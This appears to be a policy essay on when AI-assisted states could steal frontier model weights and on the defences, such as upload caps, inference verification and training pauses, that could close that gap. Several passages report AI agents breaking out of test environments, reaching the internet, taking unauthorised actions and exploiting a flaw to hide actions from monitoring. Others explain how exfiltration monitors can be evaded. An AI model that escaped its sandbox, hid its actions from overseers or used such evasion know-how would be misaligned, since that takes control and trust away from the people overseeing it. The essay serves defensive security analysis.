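Models have improved greatly since February, and the Zero Energy results suggest that offence is now at or ahead of Dean's five hours. It may be impossible to grade the 2027 figures from public evidence. Existing tests are becoming too easy, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified benchmarking process.

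Experts also disagree about which trend to extend. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that the newest models were on trend and should have surprised nobody. He cited, among other examples, an early-2025 prediction that the best score on a programming benchmark would reach 87 per cent in early 2026. Most leading models scored about 80 per cent, and Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* describes an index of models' ability to write exploits and break into realistic systems, on which Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol are far above the earlier trend. That index measures skills closer to those a state would need to steal weights, so a forecast based on general programming skill is likely to predict the danger too late.

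### Defence in late 2026

Laboratory security is near or below the security level 3 (SL3) that Dean projected for December 2026. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much further behind. Anthropic says it still falls short of SL3 on protection against insiders. In a mid-2026 review of the scenario, AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved an SL3 rating, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. It added that security might be better for model weights alone. No one has tested whether any laboratory meets Dean's 95 per cent standard.

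No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, but Dean didn't expect one until early 2027, so this part of the forecast can't be judged yet. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, but as far as AI Futures Project knows, this has not happened. The alleged distillation of American models may also have made weight theft less urgent for China.

Dean also assumed that 20 of the 2,000 people with access to the leading company's most important secrets would be spies or under coercion by December 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has since said that he is 90 per cent sure Chinese spies are inside the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for this, but the claim is modest compared with Dean's numbers. Dean's poll gave a 51 per cent chance of at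 least one compromised person among 200 carefully selected researchers. If the same risk applied independently to each of 2,000 people, at least one spy would be almost certain, although a company with a spy on its staff is still far from losing its model weights.

The scenario's general pace has held up fairly well. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed, and the mid-2026 review raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. The scenario covers 32 months from publication to December 2027. At 75 per cent of the predicted speed, it would take about 43 months, which moves the extreme hacking horizons to around November 2028. Security work would not slip by the same amount, because much of it does not depend on AI.

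### Current dates for automated research and SL5

The danger from a stolen model grows sharply once it can automate AI research, so forecasts of when that will happen show when SL5 will be needed. AI Futures Project predicts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

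The group's preferred method looks at uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

Months to automated coding = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift would then take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is spring 2028 if counted from mid-2026. The doubling time is probably the weakest input, because it draws partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much Claude helped them, and the group thinks those estimates are probably too high.

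Methods based on revenue and on time horizons give similar dates. The three methods share much of the same model and the same authors, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the dates are right. One author gives only a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow it down.

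Companies' statements, including Anthropic's about early 2027, give similar or earlier dates. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

On the defence side, Thiergart and colleagues have kept their 2028/2029 target. According to a profile of Thiergart by MATS, a research training programme, her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, which could settle some of the design questions early. But on the illustrative 42-month schedule, a laboratory that starts in December 2026 would reach SL5 in June 2030, about two years after Kokotajlo expects an automated coder.

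### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window depends on three inputs:

Exposure window = defence date − offence date

Offence date = frontier date + diffusion lag

The frontier date is when a frontier model first becomes good enough that a state's operators could probably use it to defeat the laboratory's present defences. The diffusion lag is how long the state then waits to get such a model, and the defence date is when SL5 is working. A negative result means that the laboratory has SL5 working before the state gets the model.

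Dean's scenario gives a window of about ten months, from the theft in early 2027 to level 5 in December. The window could be longer, because the theft may have been possible before China carried it out.

Time horizons offer one way to estimate the frontier date:

Months until the frontier date = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

Suppose the frontier horizon is 20 hours today, about how long a human would need to complete the simulated attack The Last Ones, and doubles every 4.7 months. A state that needs a model with a 100-hour horizon would have to wait 11 months, and one that needs a 3,000-hour horizon would have to wait 34 months. The 100-hour figure is invented. The 3,000-hour figure comes from Dean's second poll, whose ten respondents thought an AI working inside an SL4 data centre would need a horizon of roughly that length to take over its own servers.

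The frontier dates in the middle and slow cases below are based on these waits. The fast case assumes that GPT-6 Astra was already good enough when OpenAI rated it Critical in September 2026. The lag ranges from the shortest estimate for open-weight models to about twice the usual estimate for China. For the defence dates, the fast case assumes that the laboratory starts an emergency programme in December 2026, and the middle case assumes that it starts at an ordinary pace that month. In the slow case, the laboratory sees little reason to hurry and starts a year later.

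| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier date | September 2026 | November 2027 | October 2029 |
| Diffusion lag | 4 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Offence date | January 2027 | July 2028 | December 2030 |
| Defence date | April 2029 | June 2030 | June 2031 |
| Exposure window | 27 months | 23 months | 6 months |

The laboratory is exposed in all three cases, but for different reasons. In the fast case, the window of exposure is long even though the government acts at once, and it would last 41 months without the emergency programme. In the slow case, the window exists only because the laboratory waited. If it had started in December 2026, it would have reached SL5 six months before the attacking state was ready.

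To see which input matters most, start from the middle case and change one input at a time to its fast or slow value.

| Input changed | Window with the fast value | Window with the slow value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier date | 37 months | 0 months | 37 months |
| Defence date | 9 months | 35 months | 26 months |
| Diffusion lag | 27 months | 17 months | 10 months |

The frontier date has the largest effect on the length of the window, and the laboratory has the least control over it. The defence date has the second-largest effect and depends largely on decisions that laboratories and governments can still make. In the middle case, the window would last only five months if the Task Force met its target at the end of 2028, and 17 months if it did so at the end of 2029. Slowing the spread of AI capabilities would have to lengthen the lag by almost two years to close the middle-case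 window by itself.

This ranking depends on the ranges chosen, but a narrower range for the frontier date would be hard to justify. It would exclude either the view that today's best models are already good enough for a state's needs or the view that a state needs something far better. The growth rate is also uncertain. If the horizon doubled every eight months, the wait for a 100-hour model would grow from 11 months to 19, and the wait for a 3,000-hour model from 34 months to 58.

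### The unknown threshold

No evidence shows how capable an AI must be to defeat a given security level. RAND defined its levels by the people, money, time and access behind an attack, and nobody has established what task length an AI would need to replace a given share of those people. In Dean's forecast, China's hacking horizon is between two and ten hours when the theft happens, but he did not derive the theft from that horizon, so the range is not an estimate of what the theft requires.

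His poll comes closest to giving a threshold, but it was about an AI that starts inside the data centre and has legitimate work there. A state attacking from outside might need a better model because it has to get in first, or it might manage with a much weaker one because it has its own operators and perhaps a recruited employee.

Tests of attackers alone can't settle whether AI will help offence or defence more. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to solve hard capture-the-flag problems with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even participants with some security background found the problems very difficult, but people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. RAND notes that such tests leave out any help AI gives defenders.

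Defenders' progress could raise the required horizon. Suppose it starts at 100 hours and doubles every 9.4 months as the laboratory improves, half as fast as the horizon of the attackers' models. The frontier would then take about 22 months to catch up instead of 11, and the middle window would shrink from 23 months to 12. If the required horizon rose as fast as the frontier, attackers would never catch up. Nobody has measured whether it is rising at any laboratory, or how fast.

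## What a period of exposure would look like

An exposure window would probably open without anyone at the laboratory noticing, because nothing in its own systems would change. In the middle case above, the window stays open for almost two years. During that time the state can choose when to attack, and the laboratory can still make a theft slower, riskier or less rewarding.

### Steal now or wait

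A state that can get in has to choose between stealing today's model and waiting for a later one. Defences are weaker today, but the later model will be worth more. As an invented example, suppose the current model is worth $1 billion to the state and a theft has a 30 per cent chance of success. Next year's model will be worth $3 billion, but better defences will have cut the chance to 15 per cent. Stealing now is worth $300 million on average and waiting is worth $450 million, so the state waits. If it instead expects the laboratory to cut the chance to 8 per cent, waiting is worth only $240 million, so the state steals now. A laboratory that announces a date for better security may therefore bring an attack forward.

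The state can also try to take both models, but the laboratory may discover the first theft and shut the intruder out before the second. With the original numbers, trying to take both is better than waiting if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. Good monitoring may therefore deter an early theft but leave the intruder inside, waiting for a better model.

A state can prepare for a later theft by recruiting an engineer, compromising a supplier or maintaining hidden access to a server. Moving the weights to newly built machines removes the hidden access, but a recruited engineer may pass vetting and keep access to the weights.

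The laboratory may learn of a theft late or never. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says OpenAI's models had shared their message board for months before the company noticed. A government could be slower if it depends on the laboratory to tell it. A government with good sources abroad might find out first, but it may hesitate to pass on a warning that could expose those sources.

### Twenty-four months at one laboratory

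The laboratory in the table is hypothetical. It started its SL5 build-out 18 months before the window opened and is following the illustrative 42-month schedule, so it has vetted its first custodians but has no secure chips or shielded building.

| Month | What happens | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A foreign service gets an AI model that can help it defeat the laboratory's defences. | The laboratory, unaware, keeps selling its best model from a dozen data centres. |
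| 3 | The service gets in through a contractor's account. | The service leaves the current model alone, because a failed theft would cost it the access. |
| 6 | The laboratory finishes a much stronger model for its own research. | The laboratory keeps the weights at one site and limits outgoing data there to 10 gigabytes a day. |
| 9 | A monitoring tool flags odd traffic at the site. | Staff close the alert, because rebuilding the servers would stop research for two weeks. |
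| 10 | The service has found a way to the weights. | It sends out a compressed copy within the limit, which takes about two months. |
| 12 | The shielded building is ready, but the secure chips are not. | The laboratory moves the model in early, on its existing chips, and accepts slower research. |
| 15 | An intelligence agency warns that a foreign service is running the model. | The laboratory postpones its next model and searches for the intruder. |
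| 18 | The secure chips and new software are installed and tested. | The laboratory starts the six-month switch to SL5. |
| 24 | SL5 is working. | The laboratory resumes training, knowing that the thief still has the stolen model. |

The laboratory makes several sensible decisions and still loses the model. Its cheapest chance to prevent the theft was in month 9. Suppose the two-week stop would have cost $100 million and there was a 2 per cent chance that the alert was real. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, its expected loss is $40 million, so closing the alert is rational for the company. If the theft would also do $18 billion of harm to everyone else, the total expected loss is $400 million, and the laboratory should have stopped. A government could change the decision by sharing the cost of false alarms or requiring an investigation.

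The early move in month 12 comes too late to protect the stolen model, but it protects any successor the laboratory trains or runs in the building. Without the warning in month 15, the laboratory might have trained that successor on machines the intruder could still access.

### Limits on outgoing data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* notes that a cap on outgoing data is relatively simple to enforce. The cap does not stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a disk, which *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) identifies as the only other way to get them out of a data centre.

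A 5-terabyte model takes 500 days to leave at 10 gigabytes a day. Compression can shorten this a great deal.

| Data the thief can send per day | Full copy, 5 terabytes | Compressed to a tenth | Compressed to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 500 days | 50 days | 5 days |
| 100 gigabytes | 50 days | 5 days | 12 hours |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 5 days | 12 hours | About 1 hour |

RAND advised developers to assume that the time available would shrink tenfold. On that assumption, a laboratory that counts on having 500 days has at most 50 to notice the leak and stop it.

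The cap also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends its customers about a terabyte of text a day, and that a frontier model is about the same size. By that estimate, a cap alone would delay the theft by about one day. But copying the model that quickly would make every customer request fail for 24 hours, which OpenAI would notice, as a reader suggested under the post. A thief who wants to stay hidden can therefore use only the gap between normal traffic and the cap. If the gap is a tenth of a terabyte a day, a full copy takes ten days.

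An internal model can have a much tighter cap on outbound data. Ten gigabytes a day allows about 29,000 tokens a second at four bytes a token, which could serve a large research group but not the public. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since engineers would need permission to move large files out, but a thief could also exploit each exception.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

A thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Karvonen's filter uses another language model to flag improbable text, but a skilled attacker can hide data in text that reads naturally.

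*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server that has the seed can repeat the calculation and determine which token the model should have chosen. Tiny numerical differences between runs sometimes make more than one token legitimate. An attacker who wants to pass the check can hide information only in the choice between those tokens.

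In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the hidden information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 per cent of what would otherwise be possible, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, at about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

This is the most promising way to protect a model that the public can query, because it slows the thief without cutting off customers. But the largest model in the tests was far smaller than a frontier model, which can have trillions of parameters. The check also fails if the attacker controls the trusted server, and it doesn't stop data from leaving by another route. It should be affordable. A model can typically process finished text three to ten times faster than it can write it, so checking every answer might add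 10 to 33 per cent to the computing needed.

### Fewer people, a small secure site and government help

Cutting the number of people with access to the weights reduces the chance that one of them works for a foreign state. Dean started from a rate of one in 200, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project. If each person carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one spy is 99 per cent among 1,000 people, 63 per cent among 200 and 22 per cent among 50. The smaller group has to run jobs for everyone else, so research slows. Removing sites lowers the risk in a similar way, but it also reduces computing capacity and, for a public model, revenue.

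A laboratory can also put only its most dangerous model in a small secure facility. IFP proposes that the government's pilot sites serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out to be critical after training. IAPS wants agencies and industry to start with a small pilot to learn whether such a site is feasible and what it costs. Such a site could be ready long before a full SL5 data centre, but it would be too small to train a frontier model, so the weights would first have existed somewhere less secure. The laboratory would have to erase every other copy, and this would not help if someone had already stolen one.

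Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. The clusters go well beyond the prototype Anthropic described in October, but no independent test of them seems to be public.

Governments can help before anyone has built SL5. IAPS suggests that the NSA offer laboratories voluntary threat detection, as it already does for other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) adds government penetration tests, staff vetting and shared intelligence. Such voluntary help burdens companies least, but it improves security only in some areas and only at companies that take part. Binding standards, with inspections and the power to suspend operations, could require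 the strongest security. They would also cost the industry most and need a new law, which may not pass in time for a period of exposure that begins in 2027 or 2028.

### Pausing to catch up

A laboratory can also delay its next model until its security has improved. Laboratories paused work several times in 2026, mostly because they were worried about controlling their models.

| Pause | What stopped | Reason given | Was it about theft? |
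|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, and the largest training run | Astra's skill at hacking | Not mainly |
| OpenAI, August | Some training, for two weeks | Agents that broke into outside systems | No |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models | No |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model that reached the internet | No |
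| Anthropic, November to January at least | Pretraining of its next model | Protection of the weights, and alignment | Yes, in part |

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI held up its biggest run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. OpenAI was responding to what Astra could do to others, though tighter security also makes theft harder. Nolan (2026) connects the other summer pauses to rogue agents at both companies.

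The September pause probably also helped against theft. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of how its agents found ways to move between systems and reach the internet while trying to break out of their test environments. A thief inside the network could have used the same openings. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found and barred internet access before it resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Neither group had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

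Anthropic's current delay is the only one explicitly meant to protect weights from theft. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if its progress is unsatisfactory. No security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and Mathur reports that it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

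A six-week delay is long enough to repair software and restrict access, but it makes almost no difference to the wait for secure chips or a shielded building. On its own, the delay would shorten the middle-case window by at most six weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants all frontier AI development to slow down, but he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He proposes laws that would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under one version, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

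### If rivals continue

A pause by one laboratory keeps attackers from stealing its next model, because the weights don't exist yet. It does little to delay the attackers' own tools, which improve as long as any leading developer keeps training new models. The state can also steal a competitor's model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was holding back its next training run in November, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

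Competition makes such pauses short. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that industry and government may need the option to buy time, including time to "develop security measures". They asked the US government to support an international effort because no company or country wants to slow down alone.

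A slowdown by all the American laboratories would help more, even if China did not join it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If the American laboratories slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so they slow down too. The article predicts that restrictions on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

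If American developers slowed down enough to delay the frontier by a year, the 23-month window in the middle case would shrink to 11 months, assuming the attackers' models were also delayed by a year. It would shrink to 17 months if their models were delayed by only six months. A two-year delay at the frontier would close the window if the attackers were delayed by the full two years, and leave 11 months if they were delayed by one. An extra year or two could therefore matter far more than six weeks, provided the security work continues at full speed during the slowdown.

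Delaying only the release of new models does much less to prevent theft. According to ChinaTalk, release delays could preserve the American lead because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But the laboratories would then hold more unreleased models, which a state has the most reason to steal. Theft is also one way a follower can catch up, so a slowdown without better security invites it.

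A slowdown would be more dependable if China took part. A Fudan University commentary on a June report by Anthropic interpreted the company's argument as requiring both the United States and China to join any meaningful pause. That condition is too strict if the aim is only to shorten the exposure window, because even a partial delay to the attackers' tools gives a laboratory time to build its defences.

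### If leading states can already steal weights

A leading intelligence service may already be able to steal from a laboratory at SL3, but AI would let it try more often. If each attempt is independent and has a 30 per cent chance of success, two attempts a year give the service a 51 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten give it a 97 per cent chance. If the service can already succeed without more help from AI, laboratories have even more reason to adopt outbound limits and smaller access lists now.

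### If offence keeps improving

The window might never close for good, because SL5 is defined by what it can stop and attackers will keep improving. This concern applies strongly to any defence that depends on having fewer software flaws than the attacker can find, but less to physical limits. A more intelligent attacker still cannot use a cable that was never installed, or send more data through a cable than its hardware allows.

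Better attackers can still get around physical limits. If they learn to compress the weights ten times further, a laboratory has to lower its cap on outgoing data tenfold or detect leaks ten times faster. People and suppliers also remain vulnerable, however secure the building is. SL5 could end the exposure for some years, but a laboratory that stopped improving its defences could become exposed again.

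### If repaired software ends the danger

Optimists expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, because software contains a limited number of serious flaws and defenders can remove them. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are some evidence for this. The company is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write, so it will depend less on others for repairs. If this works, stealing the weights by hacking could become harder even as attackers' AI improves.

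Nobody knows how many software flaws remain, and a repair can take a long time to reach users. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but did not release a new version at the time, so users stayed exposed for months.

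Even perfect software would not protect against bribed employees or recover a model that a state had already stolen. The optimists' argument that time favours the defenders is therefore a good reason to delay the most valuable models. If they are right, a laboratory that waits a year before training such a model will have much better software to protect it.
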